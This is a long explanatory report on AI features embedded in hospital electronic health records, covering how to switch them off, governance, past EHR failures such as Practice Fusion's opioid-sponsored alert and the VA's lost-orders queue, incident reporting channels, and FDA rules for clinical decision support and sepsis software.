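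Turning off a feature can mean hiding its output or stopping the computation. If a hospital only hides a sepsis score, it can keep comparing scores with outcomes and find out when the score is safe to use again. But the hidden score may still feed a patient list or staffing report that nobody disconnected, and a hidden generative feature may still send patients' records to an outside company's servers. Stopping the computation prevents both problems, but the hospital then has no new scores to compare with outcomes. Hiding the output is usually better if the model's only problem is that it has become inaccurate, but the computation has to stop if the problem is privacy or an agent that is writing to the record.

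### Features that start on and features that start off

When a feature is off by default, someone at the hospital has to decide to use it, and that is a natural time to test it. The hospital could miss this step if the feature is on by default, because someone has to notice it first. An auditor can compare the list of active AI features before and after each software update and ask who approved any new ones.

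Buying a feature and activating it can be separate decisions. Penn State Health contracted for Epic's full AI package ahead of its planned switch from Oracle Health in late 2026, then began choosing which features would be ready at launch and which would wait, according to *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic's entire AI suite* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the hospital plans to deploy the features gradually, with clinical oversight. Going slowly makes sense because checking them could take a long time. If all 50 were generative and reviewers read 300 texts for each at ten minutes a text, the first round of checks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one full-time clinician. The hospital would then have to repeat some of the checks after each update.

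Other health systems have moved much faster. Inspira Health launched Epic with 50 AI tools at once, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools*. Parkview Health in Indiana gave 18 generative features to all its clinicians in October 2025, having used AI scribes systemwide since early that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*. A simultaneous launch gives everyone the benefits sooner, but it makes failures harder to trace. If discharge delays rise the next month, any of the 18 features could be the cause, and there is no department without them to use for comparison.

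UW Health in Wisconsin keeps its most thorough reviews for new features and speeds up reviews of those that resemble ones it has already checked, its chief information officer says in Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace*. This saves effort, but two features that look alike can use different prompts or draw on different parts of the patient's chart. A short test on local records would catch many of those differences.

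### Committees, and the people who cannot find them

Finlayson and colleagues recommend a governance committee that combines technical knowledge of the AI with experience of using it in care. Such a committee typically approves new features, reviews monitoring results and decides what to turn off. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital network, lists data science, legal, finance, human resources, enterprise risk and clinical documentation among the departments that lead its programme. Nurses noticed the problem at Michigan, but nursing is not on Hackensack's list. Nurses may still sit on the committee through another department.

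In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. It has seven parts:

- policies and governance structures
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

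The guidance recommends that hospitals match monitoring to risk, so a sepsis score should get more attention than a tool that drafts appointment reminders. It is voluntary and does not set error rates at which a hospital must act. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), an account of a session for hospital leaders, describes the playbook for AI governance as "still being written".

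A committee that meets monthly also needs someone who can act between meetings. It can give a person on call the authority to hide any feature immediately, then confirm or reverse the decision later. Staff on every shift need to know who that person is.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, opens with the story of Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones. Susan spends a week looking for someone who can override her hospital's scheduling software. She finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work.

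Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. Some said the scheduling software, Timpani, had given them six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Wells and Park say their sample is too small to show how common such experiences are.

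HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed Timpani with the software company Palantir, so it is not an embedded feature. HCA says nursing leaders make the final decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). HCA also objects that the views of 16 union members cannot measure whether the software works. That is a fair objection, but HCA and the nurses could both be right. A manager may have the power to change a schedule while a nurse on the night shift cannot find out which manager, or the manager may seldom use it. HCA Healthcare (2025) credits Timpani with saving nursing leaders hundreds of hours, and every override uses some of that time. The number of schedules that managers changed, and how long nurses waited for an answer, would be better evidence than either side has offered.

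### The case against quick shutdown

An alert with many false alarms may still help some patients. At Michigan, the alert flagged 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or roughly 17 a month, so a month without alerts would lose about that many warnings. It is unknown how many of those patients would have been treated sooner, since staff may have ignored the alert or received it too late.

Evidence from other alerts suggests that switching off a working one could do serious harm. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters with TREWS, a different sepsis alert. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not compare hospitals with and without the alert, and patients whose doctors respond quickly may differ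 in other ways. Kaiser Permanente estimates that its own warning system, Advance Alert, saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media. That is the operator's own figure, but even if the true number is a fraction of it, an unnecessary shutdown would lead to avoidable deaths.

Staff may also have come to depend on the feature. A ward that has had sepsis alerts for three years may have stopped doing the routine checks that the alerts replaced, and new nurses may never have learned them. If the alerts stop without notice, staff can mistake their absence for a sign that no patient has sepsis. The hospital therefore has to tell every shift that the alerts are off and restart the old checks at the same time.

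Replacing the feature with another product takes longer. Inspira expected its new Epic system to let it turn off around 100 outside applications. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* reports that Mahaska Health in Iowa dropped AI pilots that Epic's own plans were likely to duplicate. Both choices simplify a hospital's software but can leave it with fewer alternatives when an Epic feature fails. Starting again with another alert is slow too. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites interviews with 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres, who found that introducing sepsis alerts took a lot of resources and that tuning the alerts and getting clinicians to accept them were major obstacles.

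These are reasons to choose the smallest step that removes the danger. If there are too many alerts, the hospital can raise the threshold, silence repeats or send alerts to a central team before turning them off. But if an agent is entering wrong drug orders, the hospital should stop it first and investigate afterwards, because each further hour adds errors to the record.

If the software keeps calculating scores while alerts are paused, a hospital can compare patients who would have triggered an alert with patients who triggered one before the pause, looking at how quickly they got antibiotics and how many died. Neither Michigan paper makes that comparison, which would have been hard to interpret in spring 2020 because the pandemic had changed so much else about patients' care.

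## Documented failures and how they came to light

Nurses at Michigan knew something was wrong with the sepsis alerts because there were too many to answer. Other failures give staff no such sign. In one case, an EHR vendor took money from an opioid maker to show doctors a pain alert that looked like ordinary medical guidance. In another, the EHR at a veterans' hospital accepted doctors' orders and never delivered them. Neither case involved AI, but in both, government investigators could work out who knew what, and when, from internal emails.

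### A pain alert paid for by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its EHR for free and made its money from advertising and from drug companies that sponsored alerts. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reported that such alerts were legal if they followed established medical guidelines. In January 2020 the company admitted to taking kickbacks and agreed that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) was true.

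The opioid maker, "Pharma Co. X" in the court papers, was Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin and pleaded guilty to its part in the scheme that November, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. When talks began in 2013, the two companies discussed a tool to check patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped it. By March 2015 Practice Fusion's sales staff knew that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become more cautious, and they offered an alert to counteract the decline. One employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, then told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

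The $959,700 contract took effect in March 2016. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not promote Purdue's own products. An auditor who read it would have learned that a drug company was paying for the project, but not the company's reason for doing so.

The alert went live on July 6, 2016, in three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a treatment plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. The doctor then chose from a menu of nine options, which listed opioid therapy as prominently as physical therapy or ordinary painkillers. The opioid option included extended-release opioids, which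 act for longer and carry a higher risk of overdose.

Purdue's marketing staff had asked for the alert to include extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved the change. Federal guidelines published that March advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release opioids if they used any, and to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies had read the guidelines before the launch, but the alert still offered extended-release opioids for patients with less than severe pain, including those who had never taken an opioid.

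The alert fired about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but this is weak evidence that the alert changed their behaviour, because it fired for patients in pain and the clinicians who saw it probably treated more pain anyway. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions had shifted towards extended-release opioids since the alert's launch, but that comparison had no control group. The *Statement of Facts* gives no count of patients harmed, and the evidence of the companies' intent is much stronger than the evidence of the alert's effect.

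The alert was a set of fixed rules, not machine learning, and it worked as designed. A hospital that tested it the way hospitals test sepsis scores would have found that it correctly picked out patients who had reported pain. The problem was the menu, which a doctor could at least read and compare with the guidelines. If a vendor tilted a trained model or a language model's prompt towards a sponsor's drug, each suggestion might look reasonable by itself. An auditor would have to compare the suggestions with guidelines across many patients and ask who paid for the feature. Vendors must disclose the funder of a predictive feature as one of its source attributes, but only until December 28.

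### From a missing brain scan to a criminal case

When US attorney Christina Nolan announced the Practice Fusion case, she said her office had discovered it but did not say how, according to Courthouse News' *US Attorney Announces $145M Settlement in Opioid Case*. Seven Days traced the discovery to a malpractice suit against a doctor who had never used the company's alert.

Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013 after her doctor had diagnosed migraines. Her husband sued, and her electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered a brain scan, which she never had. Owen Foster, the federal lawyer defending the clinic, suspected that its record software, made by eClinicalWorks, had failed to send the order. The husband settled before Foster finished his inquiry, so nobody has established whether the software was at fault. Foster's office kept investigating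 eClinicalWorks, which settled for $155 million in 2017 without admitting wrongdoing. The office then used what it had learned to examine other vendors, and a civil fraud inquiry into Practice Fusion uncovered the opioid deal.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over. Prosecutors continued part of the investigation in secret. The company cooperated and removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. Steven Mack, a former sales executive, later admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop, according to the department's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*.

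### What the settlement required

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil claims also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and an accusation that the company had obtained federal certification by misrepresenting its software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company did not admit those additional allegations.

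For three years it also had to pay for an independent oversight organisation, which had to approve any sponsored alert before release. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), that organisation had to consult medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor. Other terms covered the whole EHR. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required the company to:

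- keep a current list of bugs on its customer website, with the date someone first reported or found each one
- tell users promptly about patient safety problems and how it had resolved them
- keep every version of its code that it had used for government testing or certification

A hospital could ask for similar terms in a contract for AI features. Old versions are especially important for these features, because without them nobody can rerun the model that produced a harmful output.

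In 2022 prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied its overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, failed to pay some of the overseer's expenses, and failed to replace the overseer after it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

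### Undelivered orders at Veterans Affairs

It is unclear whether software lost the order for Monachelli's scan, but software did lose thousands of orders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). On October 24, 2020, the VA began replacing its own electronic health record system with one from Cerner, now part of Oracle, at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington. The department's inspector general reviewed what followed in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022).

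A doctor placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list, and some locations on the list did not match the type of order. If the doctor chose one of those, the software accepted the order without warning and sent it to an "unknown queue" instead of the clinic or laboratory. Hospital staff could not open this queue directly until March 2022. The VA's old EHR would have refused the order and alerted the doctor.

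Four days after the launch, a technician reported missing orders after patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. The next day the vendor's service desk found more than 2,000 missing orders. By June 2021 the software had failed to deliver 11,043 orders, 8,531 of them for radiology. VA clinicians then reviewed 1,286 orders and found 149 cases of harm.

| Harm | VA definition | Cases | Example |
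|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanent loss of function, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 | A homeless patient at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment, later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and went into hospital |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never received compression stockings and needed urgent care |
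| Minor | No injury and no extra care | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment |

The inspector general did not independently check the VA's data. By the VA's own definition, the 95 minor cases involved no injury, which leaves 54 that were more serious. The VA's deputy secretary blamed unfilled orders mainly on human error and objected to counting the radiology orders. The inspector general rejected both points, because the software had indicated to doctors that invalid orders had gone through and because staff had to deal with each radiology order by hand.

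Cerner's customers had been discussing the queue on a user forum since 2014, and a company leader said that every customer had it. The inspector general found no evidence that the company had given the VA usable information about it before the launch. After seeing a draft of the review, Oracle Cerner produced a document claiming that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and their supervisor denied knowing about it, and VA officials could not find the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

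Senior VA officials learned of the harm in late 2021. In April 2022 the director of the EHR programme nevertheless told Congress that there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients. In June the director told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had run the report that morning and found 522.

A VA OIG (2024) report still listed the queue among the inspector general's past findings. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the VA plans to double its rollout of the Oracle system in 2027. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a former Oracle employee's unproven allegation that she lost her job for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans.

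An AI agent that places orders could fail in the same way, since its log might show only that the EHR accepted the order. An auditor should also check that the laboratory or clinic received the order.

### Why harm from AI leaves fewer traces

The VA could count the harm because the queue listed every failure. Even so, the review took about 1,050 hours of staff time, or seven hours for each case of harm it found, because only about one in 24 of the orders reviewed had led to moderate or major harm.

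Embedded AI rarely leaves such a list. When a model misses a sepsis case, for instance, there is no alert to review. A hospital may not have saved the chart summary that left out a drug allergy, and once a doctor signs a note containing an AI error, the error looks like the doctor's own. The patient was usually ill already, so reviewers also have to judge what would have happened without the error. The person who reports the incident may not know that a model was involved.

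### Where a report can go

In the US, someone who does suspect an AI error has several places to report or publish it.

| Channel | Who must report | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals, for certain harms involving medical devices | Anyone, in a public database with patients' names removed |
| Patient safety organisations | Nobody | The organisation and the hospital; others see pooled findings |
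| Vendor notices | The vendor, if its contract or device rules require it | Usually only customers |
| Research papers | Nobody | Anyone, though some journals charge |
| Lawsuits | Nobody, but a court can order a vendor to hand over documents | Anyone, unless the court seals the filings |
| ECRI's reporting network | Nobody | ECRI, which tells the person who reported what it found and may publish an alert |

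**FDA device reports** are the only channel here with a broad legal duty to report. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. But many embedded features are not legally medical devices, so these duties do not apply to them. Even when the duties apply, someone must first suspect the device, which is harder with a missed warning than with a broken pump.

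**Patient safety organisations** collect and analyse hospitals' reports of errors. A 2005 federal law keeps this material confidential and largely out of court, so staff can be frank about their mistakes. ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical equipment, runs one with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and it has gathered more than 8 million reports. Since 2013 it has had a standard way to report health IT hazards (Eddy, 2013, *ECRI Institute Launches Health IT Hazard Reporting System*). But because the reports are confidential, another hospital using the same faulty feature cannot look them up. Seven Days quotes a 2019 investigation by Kaiser Health News and Fortune, which found that thousands of reports of deaths, injuries and near misses linked to EHRs had "piled up, largely unseen".

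Vendor notices could reach every affected customer quickly, since the vendor knows who has the feature, but only if the vendor recognises a problem and is willing to disclose it. In the VA case, the vendor regarded the queue as a normal function, so it may have seen nothing to warn about. A customer can ask for a bug list like Practice Fusion's, but a list on a customer website is little use to outside researchers or to hospitals still deciding whether to buy.

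**Research papers** give the most detail about how often a feature is wrong, as in the tests of Epic's sepsis score, but they are slow to appear. Michigan's results came out three years after Epic released the score. Most such work comes from university hospitals, and researchers usually count errors rather than injuries. A contract may also stop them from naming the vendor.

**Lawsuits** can force a vendor to hand over its files, which no other channel in the table can do. Much of what the public knows about Workday's hiring software and the British Post Office's accounting system came from lawsuits. But a patient has to suspect the software before suing over it, and Monachelli's husband sued the doctor. A settlement can also end a case before anyone finds the cause, as his did.

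ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI extended it to AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who submitted it. If it believes a device is hazardous, it also notifies the manufacturer (ECRI, *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*). The network accepts reports on tools that are not medical devices, so it can cover features that the FDA's system misses.

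The network still depends on people choosing to report, and staff often don't. TechNation, a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, quotes a clinician who saw one device problem "all the time" but had found a workaround. Nurses who ignore a bad alert do much the same. The public may also not learn which product failed. ECRI's annual *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* leaves out problems specific to one model or supplier.

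### Harm, error and allegation in 2025 and 2026

ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were not sure whether they had. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

This does not mean there were 11 injuries, because an error can reach a patient without doing harm and two respondents could be describing the same incident. ECRI's figures also do not separate embedded features from other AI tools. The number of respondents who were unsure may be the more useful result, because it is their job to know.

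The other recent evidence about AI in health records consists mostly of measured errors and allegations. Mount Sinai's audit of Epic's chart summaries and the review of AI visit notes at Davis measured errors but did not follow patients to check for harm. The nurses' complaints about HCA's scheduling software, which is not an embedded feature, are allegations. None of these sources identifies a patient injured by an embedded AI feature, but given how the reporting channels work, this is weak evidence about how many such patients there are.

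Banks reveal even less. A customer may complain when a fraud model wrongly blocks a payment, but only the bank can see whether hundreds of others had the same problem.

A hospital can look for harm itself by adapting the VA's method. It would take signed notes in which reviewers found a serious AI error, have clinicians read what happened to the patients afterwards, and grade any harm on a fixed scale. If these errors caused harm as often as the VA's lost orders caused moderate or major harm, reviewing 100 flawed notes would find about four cases. The hospital could then send any cases it finds to the vendor and ECRI, with the draft, the signed note and the model version.

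## When the FDA treats embedded decision support as a medical device

Manufacturers and hospitals have to report injuries to the FDA only if a medical device may have caused them. Whether an embedded AI feature is a device depends on its purpose, so the same EHR can contain some features that are devices and some that are not. For example, the FDA regards software that alerts a nurse to sepsis as a device, but not software that stores the patient's temperature.

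### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, excluding several kinds of software function from the definition of a device. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains most of these exclusions. One covers hospital administration, including billing, appointment schedules and inventory. A model that predicts which patients will miss appointments probably falls under it.

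Another exclusion covers software that stores, transfers or displays "the equivalent of a paper medical chart", on three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of software certified under ONC's programme. The vendor must not intend the software to interpret or analyse the records to diagnose or treat disease. According to FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?*, the agency is unlikely to regulate software that fails only the certification condition.

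Many embedded AI features fail the last condition because their purpose is to analyse the record. The exclusions apply to each function separately, so the FDA can regulate a sepsis alert without regulating the chart around it. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?* points out that the health secretary can also undo the record-keeping exclusion, after public notice and comment, for a function found reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

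### The four conditions for decision support

Software that analyses records can still fall outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- Signals: it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment such as an ECG.
- Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
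- Recommendation: it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Review: it lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The vendor is the first to judge whether its software meets all four criteria. The FDA's guidance on how it interprets them does not bind vendors or courts. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that the final version, issued in September 2022, exempted much less software than the 2019 draft. The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and corrected a few lines on January 29.

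### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Innolitics, a regulatory consulting firm, publishes transcripts of both versions. Its *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) contains the 2022 text, despite the title, and its *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) contains the corrected 2026 text.

| Question | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | A score or probability for a specific disease fails the recommendation condition | The FDA dropped that sentence and does not intend to regulate some longer-term scores |
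| Time-critical decisions | Software fails both the recommendation and review conditions | Software fails the review condition |
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Reviewing the basis | The vendor should describe the inputs, logic, data and validation in plain language | Much the same, with detail suited to the user and the most relevant facts first |
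| Information the software may use | Its relevance must be well understood and accepted, as in ordinary conversations between clinicians | Accepted sources must support its relevance, even if clinicians do not usually discuss it |

According to its 2026 examples, the FDA does not intend to regulate a score that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It still treats the score as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA also does not intend to regulate estimates of the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, but it still regulates predictions of death in hospital that use near real-time measurements to guide urgent care.

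The guidance does not draw an exact line between these cases. A 30-day readmission risk score falls somewhere in between, and a vendor could reasonably argue that it is not time-critical. But the FDA still lists software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily measurements as a device, so the vendor could be wrong.

The 2022 guidance's examples of devices included software that identifies possible opioid addiction. The 2026 guidance omits this example and doesn't specify how the FDA would now treat such software.

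Lawyers disagree about how much the updates changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) sees a significant shift. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls them more than minor and finds it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment first. The size of the change depends on the feature, since vendors of longer-term risk scores gained a great deal while vendors of sepsis alerts gained almost nothing.

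Even for the longer-term scores, the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules. It still considers these scores devices under the statute, and a later administration could withdraw the promise without an act of Congress.

The 2022 version also warned that clinicians may be more likely to accept software's advice uncritically if it offers one answer instead of a list. The 2026 version drops this warning, though it still says that urgency makes over-reliance worse. In the study of drafted replies to patients, doctors saw one draft at a time with no alternative, and most missed each of four planted errors. This suggests that the FDA should have kept the warning.

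### Three features under the test

The FDA's guidance explicitly covers sepsis alerts. It has no example of a drafted reply to a patient, and its examples of summaries do not quite match the summaries in EHRs, so the last two columns below are an interpretation of the 2026 text.

| Condition | Sepsis alert | Drafted reply about stopping a blood thinner | Chart summary that suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
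| Signals | Probably meets it | Meets it | Meets it if the software reads the radiologist's report and not the scan |
| Information | Probably meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Recommendation | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Fails if it gives one instruction, though the FDA may not enforce | Meets it with a list of diagnoses; fails with one, though the FDA may not enforce |
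| Review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what the draft shows the clinician | Depends on what the summary shows the clinician |
| Likely result | Device | Outside FDA oversight only if the clinician can check the basis | Outside FDA oversight only if the clinician can check the basis |

The sepsis alert is probably a device, based on another of the FDA's examples. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from an EHR to detect deterioration fails the signals condition, because repeated measurements count as a pattern. A sepsis score that uses hourly vital signs may fail it too. A vendor could try to avoid the FDA's example by displaying the score in a patient list without an alarm, but a prediction of sepsis within hours would still be urgent.

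Whether the drafted reply is a device depends partly on who receives the advice. In the FDA's view, software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device. If a nurse reviews the draft before sending it, the vendor can argue that the recommendation goes to the nurse. That argument fails if the hospital lets the software send replies by itself. It is also weak when a patient's message describes symptoms of a blood clot, because the situation is urgent. A reply that only confirms an appointment is administrative, so these questions don't apply.

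A plain summary of the chart is less likely to be a device, because the FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the recommendation condition. Adding a diagnosis makes it harder for the software to qualify as a non-device. The 2026 guidance allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but the clinician must still be able to review its basis. The FDA also recommends that the inputs "do not omit material information". Epic's hospital summaries at Mount Sinai used only a small part of each patient's notes, so a vendor that added a diagnosis to such a summary would have to show that the software had not skipped notes that pointed to a different one.

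An agent that places an order without asking a clinician would probably fail the recommendation condition, because the FDA interprets that condition as covering software that informs a professional's judgement, and the agent would replace that judgement.

### What FDA review adds

In April 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis. The product had no existing equivalent, so it went through the De Novo process, in which the FDA assigns a new type of device to a risk class and sets rules for it. Later products of the same type can use the 510(k) process, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

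The order by FDA (2024) sets rules for sepsis software, starting with the evidence a company must provide. The company must test the software on patients who represent its intended users and whose data it did not use for training. It must justify its definition of sepsis on clinical grounds, report results for each study site and relevant demographic group, and show what happens when inputs are missing. It must also test whether staff interpret the output correctly.

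The labelling must describe the definition of sepsis used in testing and the inputs in detail. The source attributes that EHR vendors have had to disclose left gaps on both points. A hospital could see from the label whether a score predicts billing codes and whether it relies on a doctor's order for antibiotics.

After launch, the company must keep checking how well the software performs in real use, look for the causes of any change, and have a way to tell users about current performance. It must also report injuries and malfunctions.

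Devices also face stricter change control. The FDA (2026) clearance letter to Bayesian Health, another sepsis company, states that manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes, even those that need no new FDA review. Larger changes can require a new submission. An EHR vendor whose feature is not a device can change the model whenever its contracts allow.

These requirements do not guarantee good evidence. According to The Regulatory Review, the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and fewer than 2% of those cleared had support from randomised trials. A 2025 analysis cited in the same article found that most public 510(k) summaries lacked details of the study design, sample size and patients' demographics.

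### Reviewed sepsis software and the scores inside EHRs

The ImmunoScore uses up to 22 measurements from the EHR to place a patient in one of four risk categories. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes a test on 746 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied training data. Physicians read the charts to decide who had sepsis, and the table counts a patient as septic if most of them thought so.

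| Risk category | Patients | With sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 13% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 37% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 70% |

The AUC was 0.81, and 0.84 among patients on whom all the physicians agreed. If a hospital acted on the top two categories, it would catch 124 of 151 sepsis cases, or 82%, and 40% of the patients it acted on would have sepsis. But the study counted 164 septic patients in all, 13 more than the 151. The software gives no result if a required input is missing, which may explain the difference. Counting those 13 as missed lowers the share caught to 76%.

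The FDA worried that the seven septic patients in the low-risk category might get treatment too late, so Prenosis supplied an extra analysis of their outcomes. None died in hospital, and one went to intensive care within 24 hours. The FDA also wanted physicians from other hospitals to judge the cases, because physicians at the treating hospitals may be biased. Prenosis had outside physicians recheck 70 cases, and they agreed with the original judgement on 68. Few hospitals would do either check in a local validation.

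These results look much better than those for Epic's alerts, 13% to 26% of which were right in the four-system test of the revised version. But the ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. About 22% of the patients in the table had sepsis, compared with 2% to 6% in the Epic test. A doctor orders the ImmunoScore once, like a laboratory test, and according to the FDA summary it is not a continuous monitoring or alert system. It also needs two blood tests that the study hospitals did not routinely run. Epic's score is mainly meant to find patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, which the ImmunoScore cannot do.

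Bayesian Health's product is a closer match. It continuously monitors adults in emergency departments and hospital wards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag inside the EHR. The FDA cleared it on April 30, 2026 as substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that company officials call it the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. Its 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, which can reflect a clinician's existing suspicion. A hospital should therefore repeat the Michigan researchers' test of Epic's score, discarding every flag that came after the first sign of treatment.

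Both versions of Epic's score went into use before the FDA had authorised any AI tool for sepsis. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in April 2024 that hospitals were using such tools without FDA review. Prenosis's chief executive, Bobby Reddy Jr., told the site that some companies were breaking the rules by marketing AI products without authorisation. Prenosis competes with those companies, and whether they broke the law depends on how a court would read the four conditions. Under the FDA's reading, a sepsis alert has been a device since at least September 2022.

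### Would more FDA review help?

Some lawyers think the FDA's reading of the statute is wrong. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that the statute's only test on this point is whether software supports or provides recommendations, and that the FDA added limits on risk scores, urgent decisions and single answers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee made similar objections and said the 2022 approach held back innovation. The legal argument is strongest on single answers, since one recommendation is still a recommendation. It is weaker on urgent decisions, because the statute requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for the advice, and a nurse with minutes to act may not be able to. The 2026 guidance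 bases the limit on urgent decisions on this review requirement alone, which makes the limit easier to defend.

Review is also slow. The FDA took almost 11 months to authorise the ImmunoScore, although the statute allows 120 days for such requests. It received Bayesian Health's submission on March 6, 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, and cleared the product almost 14 months later. Both periods include any time the companies spent answering the agency's questions.

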